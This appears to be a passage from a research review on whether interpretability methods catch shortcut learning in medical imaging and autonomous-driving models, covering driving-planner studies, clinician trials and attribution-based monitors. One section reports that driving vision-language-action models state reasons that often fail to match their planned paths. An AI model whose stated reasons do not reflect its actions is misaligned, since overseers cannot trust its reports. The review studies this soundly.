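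Their knowledge of the process is valuable because some of the rules are unwritten, as *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* also notes. But they are describing their own experience, which outsiders cannot use to check a particular product.

European products are even harder to compare. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of approved AI devices like the FDA's. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored medical AI products on how much information about them was public. Products with peer-reviewed publications scored 22.7% to 60.9%, and those without scored 6.4% to 11.8%.

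### Explanations inside products

Some products show doctors an explanation, but that is not evidence that the manufacturer audited the model. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, examined 104 products that the FDA had cleared to help interpret medical images. Offering no explanation was the most common approach, largely because 59% of the products only move urgent cases to the front of the queue and do not mark the image. Most of the products that offered an explanation marked a location with a box or heat map. Five described features in words, five gave measurements and one displayed similar cases from its training data. None offered counterfactual images.

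A box marking a suspected tumour doesn't show whether the manufacturer examined thousands of such boxes for signs of a shortcut, or whether anyone changed a suspect feature to see if the prediction changed. Windecker and colleagues did not collect information on interpretability audits, so their review cannot show how many manufacturers carried one out. Manufacturers may have little reason to volunteer the information, since the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance treats explainability as important but not mandatory, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*.

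### The missing record of manufacturers' own audits

Outside researchers can audit only the models they can obtain. Developers refused to give DeGrave and colleagues the weights of ModelDerm's newest version and other prominent dermatology models. Their sample therefore favours older academic models and phone apps that include the network in the download. These could be worse than products that run on a company's own servers, perhaps because their developers had fewer resources, or they could be better, and the audit cannot show which.

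Companies' unpublished audits also distort the record. Suppose eight new products each have a serious shortcut. In one case, the manufacturers' audits find five of the shortcuts, the companies fix them before release, and outside researchers later expose the other three. In another case, no manufacturer audits anything, all eight products go on sale, and outside researchers expose three. The public would see three faulty products and no successful audits in both cases, even though audits caught five of the eight shortcuts in the first.

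Companies also have little reason to publish an audit that found nothing or missed a fault discovered later. Without these results, outsiders cannot calculate how often manufacturers' audits succeed. Google's work on eye photographs and X-rays is a partial exception, since Lang and colleagues published their method and awkward findings such as the eyeliner. But they audited research classifiers, so their results do not show what Google does before it releases a medical product.

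The researchers behind the August 2026 study told AuntMinnie that the FDA receives some information through channels that doctors cannot see, and that a lack of public evidence does not prove the agency is failing to do its job. Diab and Lotter recommend mandatory checklists for the public summaries and a performance database run by a third party. Both proposals concern performance tests, so a manufacturer could comply with them without disclosing whether it had audited which features its model relies on.

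## What has exposed shortcuts in driving models?

Many driving models learn by imitation. Developers record people driving and train a network to predict what the driver did next from the camera images and other data available at that moment. The output is usually a planned path, a list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. Drivers mostly continue what they are already doing, so a network can predict most recorded paths from the car's current motion, with little use of the cameras.

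### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and software measures how far the plan is from the path the human driver took. The plan doesn't affect the next image, which comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so a small steering error changes the next image and can lead to a larger error.

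Open-loop tests use real images and are easy to run, but their scores can favour a model that only copies the car's own motion. Closed-loop tests need a simulator, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that simulated images and traffic still differ considerably from real ones.

Suppose a test has 100 recorded moments in which a car is moving at 10 metres per second. In 95 of them the driver holds that speed, and in 5 the driver brakes for an obstacle and stops after 12.5 metres. Model A always plans to hold the current speed, which takes the car 30 metres in three seconds. Its endpoint is right 95 times and 17.5 metres too far 5 times, so its average error is 0.875 metres. Model B brakes whenever it should, but its endpoints are always 1 metre off. Model A scores better, although it would have driven into all five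 obstacles.

A closed-loop test would expose model A at the first obstacle, provided that the simulation contained one.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recorded drives, the light reliably indicates braking, so a network that receives images of the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. Once in control, that network won't start braking, because the light comes on only when it brakes, so it would drive better if the dashboard were hidden.

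The car example is a thought experiment. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues added a similar cue to two simple control tasks and three Atari video games by including the previous action in the network's input. In the games, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. They trained networks of the same design with and without the cue. Both kinds predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations, but the networks with the cue needed far more training examples to perform the tasks well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the cue predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

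Wang and colleagues compared two driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received a record of the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions to correct the car | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

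The network with more information did better on the recordings but drove only about half as far as the other network. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. The pattern fits that explanation, but the results vary widely between runs, and the comparison does not show which part of the position record misled the network.

Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier study blamed covariate shift, in which a network's own mistakes lead it into situations unlike its training data. The paper also lists several versions of the problem. In the inertia problem, a network given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a network given past observations repeats its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in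 Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses this version. Each version has needed its own fix or costly help from a human expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another.

Open-loop tests tend to miss shortcuts, whatever their cause. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe the typical pattern as low error on recorded data followed by poor performance once the model is in control.

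De Haan and colleagues also found a way to identify the misleading input without being told which it was. They trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and used the scores to estimate which inputs helped. In both control tasks, the method found the right inputs within tens of attempts. The search was open-ended and confirmed by intervention, which meets most of the requirements for a catch, but the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves. The method also needs a specially trained network and a setting where it can safely fail many times.

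### Planning from the car's own speed

Li and colleagues found a natural shortcut of this kind in leading research planners. They used nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives in which the car goes straight 73.9% of the time. An earlier team had reported that a small network without camera input could match these planners, but that network also received the human driver's past path. Li and colleagues removed the past path and trained a similar network, Ego-MLP, on only the car's speed, acceleration, rate of turn and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two planners that use cameras, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that continues straight at the current speed.

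| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | Average error (metres) | Collisions | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |

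A network that receives no images did as well on average error as the camera-based planner VAD, and better than UniAD, which also uses cameras. Without data on the car's motion, both planners did worse than a rule of always driving straight ahead. The cameras made a clearer difference to kerb collisions, a measure that Li and colleagues introduced because the usual scores barely penalise a planner for leaving the road.

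The usual scores can get worse when a planner improves. When the researchers trained their own simple planner to recognise road layout as well, kerb collisions fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres.

Li and colleagues blanked all the cameras of the driving model VAD to find out what it relied on. VAD could no longer detect objects, but its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Li and colleagues conclude that planning was largely unaffected, which is true of the average error. However, collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and kerb collisions from 2.47% to 3.71%, so the cameras were preventing some of the most serious mistakes.

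In another test, halving the speed given to VAD raised its average error to 3.19 metres. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the blank-camera test, because any planner needs the car's speed to work out where it will be in three seconds. In the blank-camera test, VAD produced nearly the same path without any view of the road, which a safe planner should not do.

A baseline without cameras and changes to the inputs revealed the shortcut. Li and colleagues looked inside one of their own networks only after these tests. They found that when the network received the car's motion, its internal map of the surroundings was most active close to the car and often behind it, instead of on the road ahead, which fits the other results.

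### Steering towards the next target point

A closed-loop score can also reward a shortcut. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) examines models that drive in CARLA, a widely used simulator. Many of these models receive their route as a series of target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The models completed most of their routes, even though they had learned only from fixed recordings and their steering errors should have built up over a long route until the car left the road.

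To find out why, the researchers trained two versions of TransFuser, a standard model, one with the target points and the other with only commands such as "turn right". They trained each version three times and tested each trained model three times on 16 routes in two towns not used in training. The version with target points completed 84% of the route on average and never strayed from it, while the version with only commands completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

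The researchers then forced the simulated car out of its lane. The models with target points planned a path straight towards the nearest one. The driver in the recordings always passes through these points, so the models had learned to head for them. Doing so brought a drifting car back to the centre of the lane.

The shortcut is dangerous when the next target point lies beyond a bend, because the model may cut the corner. At night in one of the test towns, TransFuser and another model, TCP, planned paths into the oncoming lane. TransFuser also draws a map of the road as a side task, and its map of that scene was fairly accurate, so the network had information about the bend even though its planned path followed the target point.

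Jaeger and colleagues suspected that one step in TransFuser was hurting its driving, because it averages features over the whole scene and discards their positions. Replacing that step raised route completion to 93% and cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras reduced those collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

The shortcut improved route completion, so a developer who looked only at that metric would have had no reason to worry. The researchers found the problem because they investigated a result that was better than it should have been. They compared two versions of the model, put the car in an unfamiliar position and looked at the planned paths, and did not need an attribution map.

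### Saliency maps and a sparse autoencoder

In 2017, before any of these studies, NVIDIA researchers published saliency maps for PilotNet, a network that steered a car using camera images. The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars, so they were mainly reassuring. Motzkus and Bernhard, who cite this work, point out that such maps show only where a network focuses. A map of the camera image also cannot show the influence of the car's speed when the planner receives speed as a separate number.

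Motzkus and Bernhard applied sparse autoencoders to two research planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS considers many possible paths and predicts separate scores for each, covering matters such as collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 256 features on the layer just before these scores. They then replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured the effect on each score:

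effect of feature i on score h = average of |fₕ(z) − fₕ(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

Here z is the list of feature values for one path, and fₕ(z) is the score that GTRS predicts from it.

Several features that responded to a car ahead affected all of GTRS's scores, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that GTRS has learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means a junction or a traffic light. Nobody had told them to look for this link, and it is a plausible shortcut. But the name "car ahead" comes from the scenes that activated these features most, and those scenes may also all contain junctions. A stronger test would add or remove the car while leaving the traffic light unchanged, but they do not report one.

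They also tried to improve GTRS by switching off three features, one that seemed to harm several scores and two that were closely correlated with it. None of the three was the "car ahead" feature from their traffic-light example. They measured the result on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, where every measure runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

| Measure | With autoencoder, nothing switched off | Three features switched off |
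|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The edited version scored 0.069 higher than the original GTRS, which had no autoencoder and scored 0.524. Traffic-light compliance barely changed, so the experiment provides no evidence about the suspected traffic-light shortcut.

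The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Motzkus and Bernhard scored the edited planner on the NAVSIM evaluation data and do not describe a separate set of scenes for choosing the features. If they chose the features on the same scenes, some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. With another of their autoencoders, which had 1,024 features and none switched off, the planner scored 0.552, which is 0.028 above the original. An autoencoder is meant only to reproduce the network's activations, so this increase suggests that some gains of this kind do not come from removing a bad feature.

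Caution could explain much of the rest. A car that travels less far has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, its planned paths covered almost no distance, and kerb collisions fell from 2.47% to 1.23%. Motzkus and Bernhard accept that their edited planner gives up progress for safety, although their example scenes also show it keeping to its lane better. They could separate the effects of caution and better lane-keeping by shortening the original planner's paths until progress fell to 0.538, then comparing the other measures. They could also switch off random sets of three features as another control.

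In the audit of iPad, removing the rear camera's images did not change the model's features and had no measurable effect on its output. This is not a shortcut, but a developer who assumed that the rear camera made the car safer would want to know about it.

### Detecting a hazard without braking for it

The newest research models combine cameras, a language model and a planner. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined one of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, using an interpretability method combined with intervention tests. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was in the car's lane. When there was an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths hit it.

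A network that failed to detect the obstacle would produce the same result, so the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's internal representation of the images. The probe distinguished scenes with an obstacle from matching scenes without one with an AUC of 0.998. The representation therefore contained the information, but it did not affect the planned paths enough. At 8 metres, most of the paths did slow almost to a stop, but too late.

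The failure persisted when the model was driving. In 24 reconstructions of real drives, adding a stationary car raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five. In a stricter test, the researchers stopped a car that was already in the scene. Alpamayo-1.5 hit that car 13 times in the 24 scenes where it had to brake to avoid it.

Cercola and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's reliance on its record of the car's own speed. Removing that record changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. As with VAD, some of this reliance is legitimate, because a planner needs the car's speed to calculate distances. They also report that, in 273 real scenes, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and only 0.009 with the distance to the nearest obstacle. But most of those obstacles were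 cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so a good planner might give similar results. The matched simulated scenes are better evidence because they required braking.

The researchers then tested whether the model could brake properly. Without changing its weights, they penalised any path during planning that went beyond a safe stopping point, calculated from the obstacle's exact position. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and the remaining failures were all at 8 metres, where there was too little room to stop. In the 24 scenes with a stopping car, collisions fell from 13 to zero.

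A version that estimated the obstacle's position from the model's internal activity also cut the share from 65.0% to 11.7% at new sites in the same simulator. It did not transfer to the second simulator. Even after retraining there, it did not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a moving one.

The probe showed that the developers would need to strengthen the link between detection and planning, and that better detection alone might not help. But it was the simulated tests that exposed the failure, and the work on nuScenes had already given good reason to suspect that the model was using the car's speed as a shortcut.

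Ordinary tests on recorded drives would probably have missed this shortcut, because people seldom drive quickly towards a stationary obstacle. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such moments in nuScenes. In their 273 real scenes, only 2.5% of the planned paths overlapped with an obstacle.

Other models may have the same problem. Senna, which selects actions such as slowing down or keeping speed, selected slowing down or stopping in 12% of cases when a stopped vehicle was in the way and in 12% when none was, even though its written output often mentioned the vehicle.

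### Do a model's stated reasons explain its driving?

Models such as Alpamayo-1.5 write a reason for each manoeuvre, for example that the car should slow down for a pedestrian. An auditor can find shortcuts by reading these reasons only if the planned path depends on them.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models by rewriting the models' reasons and leaving the images unchanged. They measured how far each planned path moved, subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning of the reason had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA and ORION, the average was about 3%. Deleting the reason or replacing it with meaningless filler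 had a larger effect on those two models, about 16%, so having a reason mattered more than what it said.

The researchers also checked whether the models went in the direction they had stated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may understate how often Alpamayo-1.5 did what it stated, because its reasons often describe a slight move around an obstacle. A car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right will still end up further to the right.

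In another test, researchers edited out the object that a model had given as the reason for its path, such as a stopped truck. The model's new reasons no longer mentioned the removed object, which is encouraging, but its new paths did not always match those reasons.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link, with no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path when reasons for emergency braking, turning or rapid acceleration were inserted into the same scene. Both studies give an auditor grounds to distrust such reasons, though they disagree about whether the effect is small or absent.

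Models' written answers about a driving scene can also be unreliable. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models on 20,498 questions about driving scenes, with clear images, damaged images or no images. According to the summary in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), models could still give plausible answers without usable images by relying on general knowledge and hints in the question. A text-only test is a simple way to expose this shortcut, much like blanking a planner's cameras.

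### Cars on public roads

Public evidence about cars in use comes mainly from incidents. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating about 2.88 million Teslas with the company's Full Self-Driving system. According to the Chinese news report *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (新浪网, 2026), it did so because cars using the system had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes.

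A separate NHTSA investigation concerns poor visibility. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust impaired the cameras. In July 2026, NHTSA demanded records related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". The agency thinks the document may show that Tesla knew about weaknesses in a camera-only system. If so, the company had some warning from its own work, but the reported concern was the choice of sensors, not what a network had learned.

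Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a software recall in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the new software was fully in place. The fix may have missed the cause, but people may also have been watching more closely for violations by then.

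Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) attributes them to incidents in which some cars entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of cars at 4,488, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already described three occasions when a Waymo car drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The recalls came days after the state barred the cars from its freeways, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Waymo said the closed-lane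 problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

None of these cases demonstrates a shortcut. Glare can remove the information from the image, so even a network that had learned the right features would fail. A car that enters a closed lane may not have detected the cones, may have detected them and planned badly, or may have relied on a stored map in which the lane was open. Only the reliance on the map would be a shortcut. Investigators could distinguish these possibilities by replaying the scene with and without the cones and checking the network's detections as well as its planned path, as Cercola and colleagues did with their obstacles. Only Waymo and Tesla have the recordings and networks needed for this test.

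In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) developed a monitor that learns readable rules linking conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to errors by a car's object detector. An operator can use these rules to judge when not to trust the detector, but the rules don't show why it fails. If a rule links darkness to missed objects, the detector may be relying on a spurious feature or may simply have too little light.

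In these accounts, crashes, traffic violations and other incidents on the road exposed the problems, and there is no mention of an interpretability audit finding one. The accounts are mostly press reports and summaries, so the full regulatory files could contain more, and manufacturers may have run audits they never disclosed.

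## Do people and monitors catch a shortcut when they are shown an explanation?

An explanation that reveals a shortcut prevents harm only if a person or a monitor acts on it. A doctor might see a heat map beside a prediction and ignore the prediction. A monitor, which is software that checks each prediction while the model is in use, might raise an alarm when the heat map looks wrong. Most studies of either approach test whether explanations help identify individual wrong predictions, which is a different task from discovering that a model depends on a shortcut.

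### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible.

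According to The Hospitalist, each participant saw two cases without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the AI predictions came from a standard model and three from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heat maps of the regions that had influenced the predictions. Without AI, 73.0% of the participants' judgements were correct.

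| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps gave a 2.3-point improvement that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have done slight harm or recovered nearly two thirds of the loss those models caused.

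The researchers had tried to make the fault obvious. The heat maps for the age-biased model highlighted areas outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

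The study measured diagnoses, so it does not show how many participants noticed the fault. Someone who found a heat map odd might still have been influenced by the prediction beside it. Nearly 67% of participants also did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. The result is good evidence that adding heat maps to predictions does not reliably protect clinicians like these, but weaker evidence about people who have learned to look for shortcuts.

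### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The public had to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a general-purpose vision-language model.

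AI assistance raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% overall. The table shows the change in percentage points for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. They seem to have made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge when to do so. With ten right predictions and two wrong ones, the written explanations still gave the largest average gain, about 7.7 points ((10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12), compared with 4.7 for the prediction alone.

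That advantage depends on the AI's accuracy. If a shortcut stopped working and the AI were right only half the time, the same responses would lower people's accuracy by 3.9 points with written explanations and by 3.0 without any. The AI's break-even accuracy is about 58%.

A written explanation of this kind is also unlikely to expose a shortcut. GPT-4V generated reasons to support the classifier's prediction without needing information about what the classifier had used. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited recognised signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry. A reader would have found medical reasoning even if the classifier had relied on a ruler in the image.

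The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease without a list of options. Wrong AI predictions had little effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and medical students given the same task did rely more on the AI. But only 11.5% of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The order also mattered. When physicians saw the AI's answer and its written explanation before forming their own view, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

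### Results from other trials

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it.

Some of the improvement in decisions comes from the AI's predictions. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions alone. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the maps prompted were wrong. About 60% of the reviewed studies had a high risk of bias, usually because they involved few clinicians.

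Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations help clinicians resist wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made clinicians worse at this, one had mixed results and one found no effect. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a favourable trial outside this group, illustrates why so few trials can answer this question. It used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it could not test whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice.

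Both positive studies made clinicians compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. The studies had only 10 and 16 participants, but the approach is plausible because a clinician who has to weigh two possibilities cannot simply accept a highlighted region.

Larger studies of heat maps were less encouraging. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, although the researchers had designed the maps by hand. An eye-tracking study found that doctors looked no more closely at the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe. In an emergency department that used a COVID-19 model with Grad-CAM maps during routine work, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses in response to the model. If they were ignoring the system altogether, its wrong predictions would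 have done little harm, but a map that revealed a shortcut would not have helped them either.

### Attribution maps as an automatic alarm

Software might use explanations better than people do, because it does not get tired or defer to a confident prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with two networks trained on NIH chest X-rays, one convolutional and one a vision transformer. They examined 303,768 decisions per model, each about whether one X-ray showed one particular finding, such as an enlarged heart. The decisions covered three sites, which were the NIH, Stanford, and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the site and model, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms.

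The proposed warning sign was low "anatomical enrichment", which compares the attribution inside the chest with the area the chest occupies:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest covers 55% of an image and contains 88% of the attribution, the enrichment E is 0.88/0.55 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1, and a map concentrated on a text marker in the corner would score much lower. If wrong predictions tended to rely on regions outside the chest, low enrichment would identify them.

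The researchers compared enrichment with the model's own confidence, measured mainly by how far its score exceeded the threshold for flagging a finding. They then combined this margin with a second confidence measure, the change in the score when the image was mirrored, and tested whether adding enrichment helped. The table gives the results for the convolutional network. The AUC measures how well each quantity separates correct flags from false ones.

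| Site | AUC of enrichment | AUC of the margin | Change in AUC from adding enrichment to both confidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, the change never exceeded +0.005. After accounting for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues could rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site when the monitor was calibrated at the training hospital. The changes they measured were smaller than this or negative.

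The practical difference was larger in Hanoi, where 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

Enrichment made the monitor worse in Hanoi because its relation to correctness reversed there. At the NIH, after accounting for confidence, flags were slightly more likely to be false when their maps concentrated on the chest, so training gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi the best weight was positive (+0.348). Much of the change probably came from a different mix of findings, since enrichment was nearly useless within individual findings at both sites. Recalibrating the monitor with labelled images from Hanoi corrected the sign but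 did not significantly improve its detection of false flags. At the outside hospitals, recalibration improved detection of some missed findings, raising the AUC by 0.024 to 0.052, but a hospital would need its own labelled cases to recalibrate.

### Why a map can repeat the score

As mentioned in the discussion of Grad-CAM, the attribution map in some networks adds up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The convolutional network in this study is one of them. Its score is

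z = b + (1/N) Σᵤ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u)

Here z is the score before its conversion to a probability, Aₖ(u) is the value of feature map k at position u, wₖ is that map's weight, N is the number of positions and b is a constant. The class activation map, from which Grad-CAM removes negative values, uses the same values and weights but leaves the positions separate:

M(u) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u)

Adding up the map therefore gives back the score:

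Σᵤ M(u) = N(z − b)

Suppose there are four positions and b is zero. One X-ray has the map values 8, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 2, 2, 2 and 2. Both maps average 2, so both X-rays have a score of 2. A strong map is therefore no extra reason to trust a high score.

The arrangement of the values can still be informative, and enrichment depends only on that arrangement. For flagged findings, enrichment was almost unrelated to the model's confidence. It failed as an alarm because the evidence usually lay in the chest for both false and correct flags. Enrichment would also miss some important shortcuts, such as a chest drain, which lies inside the chest region.

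### When the monitor is nearly perfect

A monitor that finds wrong predictions still has to influence the person making the decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) simulated an almost ideal monitor by using the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. To imitate a monitor's errors, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. Clinicians instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. The 259 participants chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure, and the table covers the conditions for which the monitor would withhold a prediction.

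| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the excess unneeded treatments but not the excess missed ones. When the model gave no output about a condition, the clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that missing output did not mean this. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before were largely unaffected, though the study was too small to test that difference properly.

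### One wrong decision or a flawed model

An explanation can show whether a model depends on a shortcut even when it is useless for judging whether a particular prediction is wrong.

Suppose a pneumonia model relies on a hospital's text marker, and its attribution map highlights that marker on every X-ray. The maps look equally bad whether the prediction is right or wrong, so using them to flag individual errors gives an AUC of 0.5. But anyone who looks through 50 of them has a strong reason to suspect the marker and test it. The poor results for enrichment therefore don't rule out that attribution maps can reveal shortcuts. Chapagai and colleagues did not test for dependence on any particular shortcut.

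Looking at many images can also make up for a weak signal. In an invented example, maps highlight a chest drain in 30% of images when a model relies on drains and in 10% when it does not. A single map that highlights a drain is weak evidence that the model relies on drains. Over 100 images, the auditor would expect about 30 highlighted drains in the first case and 10 in the second. Chance would typically shift these counts by 3 to 5, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. But the auditor would have to think of counting drains and know the 10% rate for models that don't rely on them. More images would not correct a method that highlights conspicuous objects whether or not the model uses them, as some gradient maps did in the planted-shortcut experiments.

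In the 2023 study by Jabbour's team, the biased models had a general fault, and the heat maps showed it. But each participant saw only three biased predictions while diagnosing patients, and nobody asked them to judge the model as a whole.

### Would trained auditors do better?

Defenders of interpretability audits can reply that a clinician at the bedside is the wrong person to test. An auditor has no patient waiting, can compare hundreds of images, and is looking for faults in the model.

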